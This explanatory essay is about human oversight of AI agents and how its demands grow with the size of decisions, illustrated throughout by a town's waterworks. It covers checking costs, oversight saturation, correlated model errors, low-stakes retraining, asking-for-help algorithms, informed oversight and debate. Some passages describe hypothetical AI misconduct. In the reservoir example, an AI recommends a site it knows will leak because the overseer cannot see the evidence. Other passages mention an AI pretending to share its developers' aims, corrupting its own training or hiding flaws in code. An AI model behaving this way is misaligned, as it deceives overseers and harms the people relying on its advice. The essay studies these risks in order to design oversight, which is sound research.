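# Human oversight of AI and the size of its decisions

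## What oversight is and what makes a decision large

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system does or proposes and have the power to change or stop it. The overseer may be one person at a screen or a process accountable to people, such as an audit team. People usually want oversight because technical safeguards leave some risk, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

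*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of oversight that computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers wrote together. Under this definition, someone is deliberately given the job of monitoring the system and intervening when necessary, and oversight succeeds if it makes harm rarer or milder. To do this, the overseer needs the right information, has to notice it and interpret it correctly, and must have both the authority to act and an action that would work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), similarly warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve the outcome.

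When a system answers one question at a time, people can check each answer. With AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, it is less obvious what to check. For example, an AI that runs a town's water supply might open a valve to raise the pressure in one district. It might also reschedule the coming year's maintenance, deciding which pumps and pipes the crews will service and when. Later, it might redesign the network, including which mains to replace and where to build a new reservoir.

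Most people would want more human attention on the redesign than on the valve. Does an AI system need more oversight as its decisions get larger, and if so, at what size does that need begin? Could the system describe the outcomes it expects in a form that lets people judge its choices?

### The forms oversight takes

The most familiar form of oversight is approval, in which the AI proposes to open a valve and waits until an operator agrees. Under live monitoring, the AI opens the valve on its own while an operator watches and can step in. Somebody may instead review a sample of the week's valve movements on Friday. Operators can also set limits beforehand, such as a minimum pressure of two bar in every district, and let the AI act freely within them.

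Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these forms by what happens if the person does nothing. When the operator is away, a valve that needs approval stays shut, while one that is only monitored opens anyway. An influential scale of automation levels places the two forms next to each other. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that these are different kinds of control, although the scale presents the second as only slightly more automated.

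Timing also matters, specifically whether the overseer reviews a decision before it takes effect, however long after it was made. An overseer who reviews the day's decisions in the evening, before any of them takes effect, can still stop a bad one, so Baum and Laux class this with live monitoring. A review after the decisions have taken effect can only improve later ones. Overseers who set limits in advance also don't intervene in individual decisions. Their work differs from ordinary design because they return to revise the limits after reviewing what the system did within them.

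One machine can be subject to several forms of human oversight at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any human could intervene. A person can control the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) lists rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions as the contents of such limits. Escalation conditions are triggers at which the agent must hand over to a person. A limit set in advance can therefore require a person's approval before the AI takes a particular action. The waterworks, for example, might require the AI to ask before it draws the reservoir below a certain level.

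These categories come from theory, but people who work with agents oversee them in similar ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who use coding agents and found that they control the agent beforehand, monitor it live and review its work afterwards. The developers also settle a plan with the agent before the work starts, a practice called co-planning that does not fit neatly under any of the usual headings. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and the researchers selected participants for their experience with agents, so the interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, but not of how common they are.

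Which form of oversight is useful depends heavily on whether the action is reversible. If an agent consults the overseer only after an irreversible act, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applies the point to sent emails, payments and changes to live databases, and says that reviewing the record afterwards cannot be the only safeguard where the remaining risk would be unacceptable. It also suggests that the system hold only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and carry on with the rest. In the maintenance plan, shutting a trunk main would wait for a signature while the crews worked on an unrelated pump.

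### What "scale" can mean

The word "large" covers at least six things. The first is the stakes of a decision, meaning how much people would lose if it were bad. The second is whether anyone can undo the loss, which is strictly part of the stakes but deserves separate treatment because it determines which forms of oversight can work. The third is the number of decisions, the fourth is the time it takes to assess one, and the fifth is how far ahead its effects reach. The sixth is the capability gap, meaning how much more able the AI is than its overseer at the task.

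The entries below are illustrative, but they show how these move at the waterworks.

| | Opening a valve | Rescheduling a year's maintenance | Redesigning the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually low: one district's pressure | Moderate: breakdowns, wasted work | High: the whole town's supply |
| Undoing it | Close the valve | Revise the plan, but not a breakdown that a skipped service has caused | Dig up the pipes |
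| Number | Hundreds a day | One plan with hundreds of entries | One in several decades |
| Time to assess | Minutes | Days | Months |
| Reach of effects | Hours | A few years | Decades |
| Capability gap | Small: operators know valves | Wider: the entries interact | Possibly very wide |

The maintenance plan is a larger decision than the valve in nearly every respect. A competent person needs days instead of minutes to check it, and its effects last for years instead of hours. The redesign is much harder to reverse than the plan, and its effects last for decades. Larger decisions are also rarer, which helps, because a town can spend months on a choice it faces once in a generation but could never spend even an hour on each valve.

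Operating the valve is usually low-stakes, but closing one too fast can send a pressure surge down the pipe and burst a main. Baum and colleagues stress that an agent's actions may each carry low stakes but have severe cumulative consequences, and that the pattern may become visible only after the harm. For example, several hundred sensible valve openings could together leave too little water in the reservoir to fight a fire, and an operator who checked each one in isolation might find nothing wrong.

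How long a decision takes to assess has little to do with how long it takes to make. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a finding by Zhu and colleagues that human oversight is hardest to scale for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify. The AI might produce its network design in an afternoon, and the town's engineers might then need months to check it.

A decision that reaches far into the future is hard to oversee for a different reason. The overseer can't wait thirty years to see whether the new network worked before approving it, so they have to judge on a forecast. If the AI supplies the forecast, it is making an outcome prediction, which is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, if the town goes ahead.

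### Demand, capacity and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms for comparing the oversight a process needs with the oversight it gets. The paper is about companies that hand parts of their AI research to AI systems, but the terms also apply to a waterworks. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is how much the available people, time, skill and tools could supply. The oversight gap is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight achieved.

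Capacity does not appear in that subtraction. Suppose the water system needs ten hours of checking a week, the staff could manage fifteen, and they in fact do four. The gap is six hours, in a town with capacity to spare. Chan and colleagues give cost and negligence as reasons why this happens. (Hours are a crude unit, since an hour from a tired reviewer buys less. Chan and colleagues avoid putting any absolute figure on demand, because people disagree about how much safety is worth how much delay, and they look only at which way it moves.)

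Delegating work to an AI can increase the demand for oversight while reducing the capacity for it. An AI that works faster than people gives them more to review each hour, and it may make more errors than they did. In AI research, faster progress could also raise the stakes of each decision about what to build next. Meanwhile, the organisation needs fewer people to do the work, so it employs fewer who could check it. Those who stay lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work by hand. A town that lets an AI run its valves may find after ten years that nobody on the staff remembers which ones stick. Gaube and colleagues see a dilemma, since using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

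None of this has to happen. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes than people do reduces the demand for oversight. AI systems also leave much fuller records of their work than human employees, and companies can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept. Automating routine work frees staff for oversight, although Chan and colleagues concede that a company may use that time to make its AI more capable instead. To find out which way the gap moves, they propose tracking, among other things, which actions an AI may take without human approval, how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how many defects appear in AI-produced work under different levels of review. The defect counts come closest to measuring the gap itself.

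*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes the capacity problem by comparing two rates. *G* is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and *H* is the number a person can meaningfully verify in that time, which means understanding what each decision does and how it might fail. Approval can be based on understanding as long as *G* is no larger than *H*. Suppose the waterworks requires a signature on every costly work order, and each order takes fifteen minutes to check. A reviewer can check 32 in an eight-hour day. If the AI revises 80 of these orders a night, the reviewer would need twenty hours each day to check them.

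On Romanchuk and Bondar's account, once *G* exceeds *τH*, the reviewer keeps signing but no longer understands what they are approving. The multiplier *τ* depends on how complex the decisions are, how expert the reviewer is and what tools are available. Adding automated checks can worsen this loss of understanding, since a hurried reviewer will see that the checks passed and skip the work order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls much the same condition "oversight saturation" and cautions that it can set in unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails.

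Romanchuk and Bondar offer an argument but no data. It is hard to dispute that enough decisions would overwhelm any fixed number of reviewers, but they don't show that any particular workplace has reached that point. They also assume that review breaks down suddenly, rather than that attention thins out slowly. They limit the claim to irreversible or costly decisions that somebody must sign one by one. It therefore excludes most valve movements, and it would not apply to an organisation that made someone responsible for whole batches of decisions.

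### Rival answers

One view is that people should step in only when the stakes are high enough. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) takes roughly this view: an agent should pause for review when human judgment would make a material difference, as with a high-stakes or irreversible action, and otherwise carry on within limits its operators have declared. One reason is that oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work on their own, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out. Another is that too many requests for approval make reviewers worse at reviewing, because small decisions take attention away from large ones. AI safety researchers have a related notion, the low-stakes setting, in which no single decision or small group of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long time counts.

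Others hold that every decision needs oversight and that only the form of oversight should change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts that people cannot approve each action once chains of actions grow long. Its companion report on agents recommends a mix of approval points, monitoring, batch review and AI assistance, depending on how risky and reversible the action is, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Anthropic measured its deployed agents and found that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often, which the companion report cites as a sign that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears". Baum and colleagues argue for a similar approach. They reason that checking each action defeats the purpose of having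 an agent, and that checking totals afterwards is too coarse to prevent harm that builds up gradually, so people must also set limits beforehand and keep revising them.

These two positions differ partly in wording. Both let the AI open the valve without being asked, within limits. Those limits count as oversight under Baum and Laux's criterion if someone inspects what happens within them and can revise them; otherwise they are only design.

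A third position is that above some level of complexity, people cannot oversee a decision unaided, however high the stakes. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting agents. The most commonly proposed remedy is scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to keep assessment reliable when the AI knows or can do more than the overseer, often with help from other AI systems. The Singapore document reports that leading developers already use AI to oversee AI internally, and that their staff may struggle to verify the oversight system itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that the monitoring agents are subject to the same risks as the agents they monitor. An outcome prediction for the redesigned water network would also be help of this kind, but it would come from the same system whose plan the town was trying to judge.

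## When checking a decision is worth its cost

Checking takes time and money, so an organisation may reasonably leave some decisions unchecked even when it has the staff to check them all. The simple model below gives a rule for choosing which ones to check. Its figures are illustrative and don't come from a real system.

Suppose an AI's decision has probability *q* of being harmful, and a reviewer who checks it first catches the harm with probability *d*. An uncaught harm causes a loss of *L*, and the check costs *c* whether or not it finds a harm. The check prevents an average loss of *q* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth its cost when that product is larger than *c*.

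| Decision | *q* | *d* | *L* | *c* | Average saving | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a valve on a quiet street | 0.1% | 0.8 | $500 | $2 | $0.40 | No |
| Opening a valve on a hospital's supply | 0.1% | 0.8 | $500,000 | $2 | $400 | Yes |
| Rescheduling a year's maintenance | 1% | 0.1 | $500,000 | $1,000 | $500 | No |

The two valves differ only in how much the town could lose. With these values of *q*, *d* and *c*, checking is worth its cost once the possible loss exceeds $2,500. That threshold would double if the AI were half as likely to err, and halve if the check cost half as much.

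Checking the maintenance plan costs more than it saves, even though the plan puts as much money at risk as the hospital valve and the AI is ten times as likely to get it wrong. The plan is more complex, so the check takes longer and the reviewer catches only one harmful plan in ten, compared with eight in ten for the valve. Approving the plan unread still isn't safe, because it carries an expected loss of $5,000. The check would remove only a tenth of that loss.

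The town could look for a reviewer who, at the same price, catches more than one harmful plan in five. It could also split the plan into ten smaller decisions. Suppose each stage had a 1% chance of losing $50,000, and a reviewer could check it for $100 and catch harm eight times in ten. The ten checks would cost the same $1,000 in total and save $4,000 on average. If the town can do neither, it should drop the plan unless it expects to gain more than $5,000 from it.

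The rule assumes that a check is either done or not done, but a reviewer can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who hand tasks to an AI. Light checking finds the obvious errors, and deeper checking means redoing calculations or consulting an expert. Under one of the paper's example formulas, the last bit of thoroughness takes twice as much effort as the first. The worker also has to redo the task when a check finds an error. Higher stakes can therefore justify a deeper check, as well as justifying a check at all. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $500,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $5,000, so a town that would go bankrupt if it lost $500,000 should check more than the rule recommends.

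*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that cases like the maintenance plan will become more common. Computing power keeps making automation cheaper, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts make verification more expensive. Some checks that people could still carry out will then cost more than they are worth, and the paper predicts that companies will deploy unverified systems rather than slow down.

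The party that pays for a check may also not be the one that suffers the loss. Even so, in an economic model from *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firms' owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which lowers the return each owner had expected. If the firms' AI systems also create a risk common to everyone, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification makes society better off, even in cases where extra verification alone would not.

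### Many decisions with the same fault

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 small decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of losing $100. On average, ten decisions go wrong and the total loss is $1,000. If the faults are independent, the total will usually be near $1,000 and will pass $2,000 only about once in 600 such batches.

Now suppose that all 10,000 decisions rely on one figure for the strength of the town's pipes, and there is a 0.1% chance that the figure is wrong. The expected loss is still $1,000, but the town loses $1 million if the figure is wrong and nothing if it is right.

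Decisions by one AI system are likely to resemble the second case, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gave copies of the same language model 50 forecasting questions and compared their errors. The average correlation was 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, and it ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 among the model families with separate figures. By a standard formula, ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent ones. A market of ten honest copies answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for one copy. The extra copies brought no visible benefit, though the market's margin of error, about five points, is too large to show that they did harm.

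Buying models from different developers may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is shared luck, because an unlikely event makes even faultless forecasters miss in the same direction. Some models may also have seen some answers in training. Multiple-choice questions give a cleaner comparison because two models can pick different wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. It recommends measuring how similarly models behave instead of counting the companies that made them.

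When one AI checks another, it matters whether they miss the same harmful decisions. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of harmful decisions would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent. If they miss the same ones, they still miss 20% together, and the second check adds cost without catching anything more.

A fault shared by many decisions does more damage than a fault in one, but it is also easier to find. Checking one of the 10,000 decisions for errors of its own costs $2 and saves eight cents on average. But if a wrong pipe-strength figure affects all of them, checking any three will expose it 99.2% of the time, assuming the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of noticing it in each. If the reviewer checks before the decisions take effect, the town spends $6 to remove most of a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million. Faults that affect fewer decisions require larger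 samples. If a fault affected one decision in a hundred, the reviewer would need to check about 373 at random to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random selection matters because a harmful decision may look ordinary.

Random sampling does very little to prevent a mistake in a single irreversible act. If reviewers sample 1% of decisions, the hospital valve decision has a 99% chance of going unreviewed, and the average saving falls from $400 to $4. The mistake happens only once, so reviewers have no other chance to catch it in time. The town would do better to sample its routine decisions and review every irreversible one beforehand, which requires somebody, or the AI itself, to recognise which decisions are irreversible.

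### When retraining can replace individual checks

In the low-stakes setting, overseers can let individual bad decisions through because only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period is much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system.

The formal version uses three quantities: *ρ* is the largest loss one decision can cause, assuming the AI behaves well afterwards; *k* is the delay, measured in decisions, before training catches up; and *T* is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an AI that does what its overseers want, within a constant multiple of *ρ* × *k* × √*T*. The limit on the average shortfall per decision then shrinks as *T* grows, halving each time *T* quadruples.

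The product *ρ* × *k* is roughly the damage an AI can do before retraining corrects it. Suppose the waterworks AI moves 300 valves a day and can lose at most $100 on each. It could lose up to $30,000 between retrainings if it is retrained every night, or $900,000 if it is retrained every 30 days. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training or take control away from people before it is retrained.

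Under these conditions, nobody has to foresee every situation the AI will face. If a new housing estate changes the town's demand for water, the AI may run the valves badly for a few days, but its overseers can train it on what happened, and the total harm stays small.

Retraining helps only if the overseers can tell good decisions from bad ones. Suppose the AI keeps the pressure steady in a way that wears the pumps out slightly faster. If nobody notices, the training will reward it for continuing, and the town may lose its pumps through thousands of decisions that each looked fine. The results of some choices also take years to appear, so overseers have to guess whether those choices were good when rewarding them. The mathematical guarantee also covers only a simple class of learning problems that excludes neural networks, although researchers have reasons to expect neural networks to behave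 similarly.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on the same condition. It outlines an argument a developer could use to show that an AI system is safe, but the argument works only where it would take many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. In a high-stakes setting, developers could no longer rely on continued training to keep the error rate steady, and a system that had only pretended to share their aims might start behaving differently. The paper suggests that some very consequential work could still count as low-stakes, such as safety research by an early advanced AI under careful conditions. For high-stakes work, it proposes applying similar techniques to the actions an AI is considering, before it takes any of them.

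Critics object that dividing every task into small decisions, in order to make it low-stakes, protects only against independent errors. Suppose three copies of an AI vote on each decision, and each copy is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If they all rely on the same false belief, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, and that belief may spoil thousands of other decisions. The critics think correlated errors are more likely than independent ones when an AI misunderstands something about the world. They conclude that an AI doing something important has to avoid catastrophe in all of its reasoning, and that nobody can treat this as a separate, smaller problem.

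Defenders concede that the risk of catastrophe cannot be separated from the rest of the work. They hope instead to train a system that stays well away from anything irreversible, which may be easier than training one that is always right. That hope depends on future training methods and does not answer the objection to splitting, which also applies to the ten-stage maintenance plan. If every stage relies on the same wrong assumption, the town may still lose the full $500,000. Dividing the plan then helps only if the town carries out the stages one at a time and discovers the fault early enough to stop.

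### The budget for each action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris argues that the more central situation for scalable oversight is one where an AI takes more actions than people have time to understand, though they could understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it. Scalable oversight then means getting better assessments for the same amount of human time. People often picture it instead as a way to judge actions that no human could understand.

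An organisation in this position has to decide how much time to spend reviewing each action. If one operator spends an eight-hour day reviewing 300 valve movements, each gets 96 seconds. The operator will notice a valve that is obviously in the wrong position. But a movement that is harmful only in combination with next week's repairs might take an hour to recognise, so the operator will miss it, even though they would have understood the problem with more time.

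Shlegeris thinks early, very powerful AI systems are likely to be dangerous in this way. Such systems may not be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by one of them would stay hidden if an AI project spent its entire budget examining it, but quite plausible that it would stay hidden under the budget the project can spare for each action. A sufficiently subtle action would stay hidden under either budget, because no project could afford the check needed to expose it.

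One example from the discussion of his argument is code review. An AI fixes a bug, runs some tests and submits the new code for approval. The reviewer has to judge how good the fix is and whether it introduces a security hole, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix. They may need to understand the surrounding code, the tests and the purpose of the change, and they can read through everything the AI did along the way.

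In the cost-of-checking model, this means that *d* depends on *c*. The maintenance plan's check wasn't worth doing because $1,000 bought only a one-in-ten chance of catching harm. If $2,000 bought a one-in-two chance, the check would save $2,500 and be worth doing. For any kind of decision, it is therefore important to know how quickly detection improves with spending. Shlegeris calls for research on this, especially for finding deliberately hidden flaws in code. He points out that larger models may learn more from each human judgement. If so, developers might do best to train them on far fewer judgements and spend much more on each.

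*NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, uses a simple formula in which the work of verifying something grows at least in proportion to its length. If it grows with the square of the length, a plan twice as long takes four times as much work to check. Once verifying candidates takes far more work than producing them, the rate of new discoveries depends mainly on how many candidates people can verify.

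That number is the throughput of oversight, or how many assessments of a given quality a budget can buy. Romanchuk and Bondar are describing throughput when they compare the decisions arriving with the decisions a reviewer can verify. Latency is how long each assessment takes to arrive, and either can be a problem without the other. With ten times as many engineers, the town could review ten times as many network designs a year, but each review might still take three months. High latency leaves the AI idle if it has to wait for approval, and if it acts without waiting, the assessment may come too late to prevent harm. Slow assessments also make continued training less effective, and in the low-stakes setting they lengthen the delay *k*, so more damage can build up before anyone corrects the system.

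### When an AI can stop asking for help

An AI could save its reviewers a lot of work by asking for help only when it needs to. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out mathematically when this is safe. In each of a series of *T* situations, their AI either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The AI never finds out how large that chance was and learns only from the mentor.

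The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of the chances in each situation, so tiny risks add up. An AI that is 99.99% safe in each situation has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 of them without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the AI's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of situations grows. They also want the AI to become self-sufficient, with the share of situations in which it asks the mentor for help falling towards zero.

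The AI needs some basis for acting without asking. The theorems assume that the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would choose there. The difference in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. If the mentor closed a valve slowly at 5.0 bar, closing it slowly at 5.1 bar should be about as safe as whatever the mentor would have done at that pressure.

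This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an AI whose rate of questions falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. An AI that asks too rarely has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, because the sections are small, but the AI makes a great many guesses.

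The danger grows quickly. Suppose an AI faces a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing about at least nine in ten sections, so it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, the AI's chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 50,000.

An AI can safely ask its mentor questions at a rate that falls towards zero if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues define "simple enough" using two standard measures of how many arbitrary combinations of answers a set of possible rules could produce. The result holds for any sequence of situations if the stricter measure, Littlestone dimension, is finite. If only the looser one, VC dimension, is finite, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. The AI has to know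 the set of rules in advance, but not which rule the mentor follows.

The algorithm gives more weight to rules that have matched the mentor's answers, and it occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep learning. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. The learning makes mistakes rare, and the queries in unfamiliar situations keep the remaining ones from being very dangerous.

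*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to AIs that must also do useful work in a world that nobody can reset, where their actions have permanent effects. The AI can perform nearly as well as the mentor while its rate of questions falls to zero. But the bound on the number of questions grows as *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of situations and *n* is the number of features that describe each one. Leaving constant factors aside, the bound for a million situations is about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. With ten features, guaranteeing a tenfold drop in the rate of questions would take 10²² times as many situations. The AI might need fewer questions, since these are upper limits, but a water network has far more than ten features.

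The researchers write that the algorithm is "not ready for practical usage". One obstacle is the number of questions it asks. Another is that it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that there is much research on detecting unfamiliar inputs in image classification but less in AI agents, where he sees the greatest safety concerns.

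*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes another way for an agent to decide when to defer to a mentor. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a huge negative reward as possible. After a long run of good results, trying something new offers little further gain and, by its estimate, risks a large loss. The agent hands control to the mentor whenever its forecast of future reward drops below a fixed level. It also does so at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. The mentor only needs to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one.

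Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that it never causes a new kind of event on its own before a mentor has, provided that a short computer program could recognise the event. The guarantee doesn't cover harms too complicated for a short program to recognise. The agent is also built on a theoretical learner that no computer can run exactly.

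Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that human supervision of every AI system may become impractical as the number of systems grows. They study an AI that can either act or do nothing, where doing nothing is always safe but teaches it nothing. They prove that an AI which acts at the first opportunity, however unfamiliar the situation, can face an infinite expected loss. Caution avoids this when enough situations are familiar. If every situation is far from anything the AI knows, it has no safe way to learn, and the best it can do is never act. At the waterworks, the AI would have to leave unfamiliar valves alone, so this approach would work only if leaving a valve alone could do no harm.

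When an AI can ask a mentor for help, oversight doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of decisions, as long as new decisions resemble old ones. A redesign of the whole network has few precedents, so an AI following these rules would have to ask about it. The answer would protect the town only if the mentor could tell a safe design from a dangerous one. Plaut and colleagues measure their AI against the mentor, so an AI that matches a careless mentor would satisfy the theorem and still be dangerous. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no mentor can do it safely almost every time.

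## Whether people can judge decisions they could not have made

Engineers at a waterworks can judge a valve movement because they have made thousands of them. If an AI designs a network that none of them could have designed, they may misjudge it, either because the AI has information they lack or because they can't follow its reasoning from the same facts.

### An overseer who knows what the AI knows

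In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), described a simple case in which oversight works. An AI chooses an action, and an overseer estimates how good it is and gives the AI that estimate as its reward. Both start with the same beliefs and revise them by the rules of probability, and the overseer knows at least everything the AI knows. The AI's best guess of the overseer's estimate then equals its best guess of the action's true value, so an AI that only tries to get a high reward will choose the action it expects to be best.

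Let *U* be the true value of an action, *A* what the AI knows and *O* what the overseer knows. The overseer's estimate is E[*U* | *O*], the average value of *U* given *O*. Because *O* includes everything in *A*, the AI's expectation of that estimate is E[ E[*U* | *O*] | *A* ] = E[*U* | *A*].

Suppose the waterworks AI has to recommend one of two reservoir sites. The hillside site saves the town $10 million if the ground holds water and costs it $40 million if the ground leaks. Everyone puts the chance of a leak at 10%, so the site is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = $5 million on average. The riverside site saves $3 million either way.

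If the overseer will read a borehole record that the AI hasn't seen, the AI gives the hillside a 90% chance of scoring 10 and a 10% chance of scoring −40, which also averages 5. The AI recommends the hillside, the better choice given what it knows, and the overseer can reject the site if the record shows a leak.

Now suppose that the ground leaks and only the AI has read the record. The AI can predict that the hillside would cost the town $40 million, and that the overseer will score the hillside at 5 and the riverside at 3. An AI trained to score well therefore recommends the hillside, and the overseer, who sees nothing wrong, rewards the recommendation.

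Giving the overseer the data may not be enough. If only the AI can interpret the borehole records, the overseer could have all of them and still not know that the ground leaks. Christiano makes this point about an AI that defends a computer system from attackers. People who observe everything the AI observes may still not understand it as well as the AI does.

Being smarter than the AI isn't enough either. Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Informed oversight* considers a strong agent that rewards a weaker one. The rewards work if they are an "efficient" estimate relative to the weaker agent, meaning the weaker agent can't tell in which direction they are wrong. A brilliant engineer who hasn't seen the borehole record fails that test.

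Taylor et al. (2016) ask how to train an AI to take actions that help the overseer assess it. Such an AI would attach the borehole record to its recommendation. But an overseer who doesn't know the record exists can't reward the AI for revealing it.

One reply is to catch a few concealed facts and penalize the AI heavily for them. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes finding any method that detects forbidden actions with a probability above zero, and making the penalty inversely proportional to that probability. If the overseer discovers the leak one time in 1,000, a score of −2,000 on those occasions gives the hillside a lower expected score than the riverside. But the AI would conceal 1,000 such facts in training, on average, before receiving its first penalty. If the method also raised a false alarm about one honest recommendation in 1,000, the average penalty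 would be the same for honesty as for concealment.

Christiano hopes to give a human overseer enough help from AI assistants that together they know everything the AI being overseen knows. This leaves open how the overseer should use assistants whose claims they can't check directly.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have found. Suppose the town's network has 50 mains, each with six possible diameters. There are about 8 × 10³⁸ possible designs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 10²² years to try them all. But an engineer given one design can take an afternoon to calculate its cost and the pressure in every district.

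Digital signatures, an example raised during a talk by Jan Leike, are also very hard to forge without the secret key, yet anyone can verify them. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims that checking is easier than producing in academic research too, including research on alignment.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, calls the two kinds of problem P and NP. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the question (formally, as a polynomial). It is in NP if a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, although nobody has proved it.

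An engineer can check some claims this way more easily than others. It is easy to check from the design whether it keeps every district above two bar and costs less than $40 million. It is harder to check whether a cheaper design would do, because the engineer sees only one design. It is also hard to check whether anything in the design will harm the town, because the design doesn't list the ways it could fail. An overseer may therefore need a second AI to look for a cheaper design or a hidden failure.

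### How a debate helps the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and that debater wins while the other loses. Developers would use these debates to train the AI. After training, it could give only its opening answer, because it would have learned to choose answers that survive a debate.

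In the paper's example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The debate goes on until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up. Alice can't switch to Hawaii midway, because that would concede that Bali was a good counter to Alaska.

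The judge of a debate hears only one of an enormous number of possible lines of argument. If both debaters always make their strongest reply, whoever wins that line would also have won on all the arguments taken together. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show where this is true.

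They also give a mathematical analogy in which a simple computer program replaces the human judge. In this analogy, longer debates let the judge settle a wider range of questions.

| What the judge has | Class of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | P | Does this design keep every district above two bar? |
| One proposed answer | NP | Is there a design that does so for under $40 million? |
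| An answer and one reply | Σ₂P | Is there one that also keeps every district supplied after any ten mains fail? |
| A long debate | PSPACE | Does the reservoir run dry in a 30-year simulation, minute by minute? |

In the third row, Alice proposes a design and Bob names the ten mains whose failure would cut off a district. There are about ten billion ways to choose ten mains out of 50, but the judge only has to check Bob's choice. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

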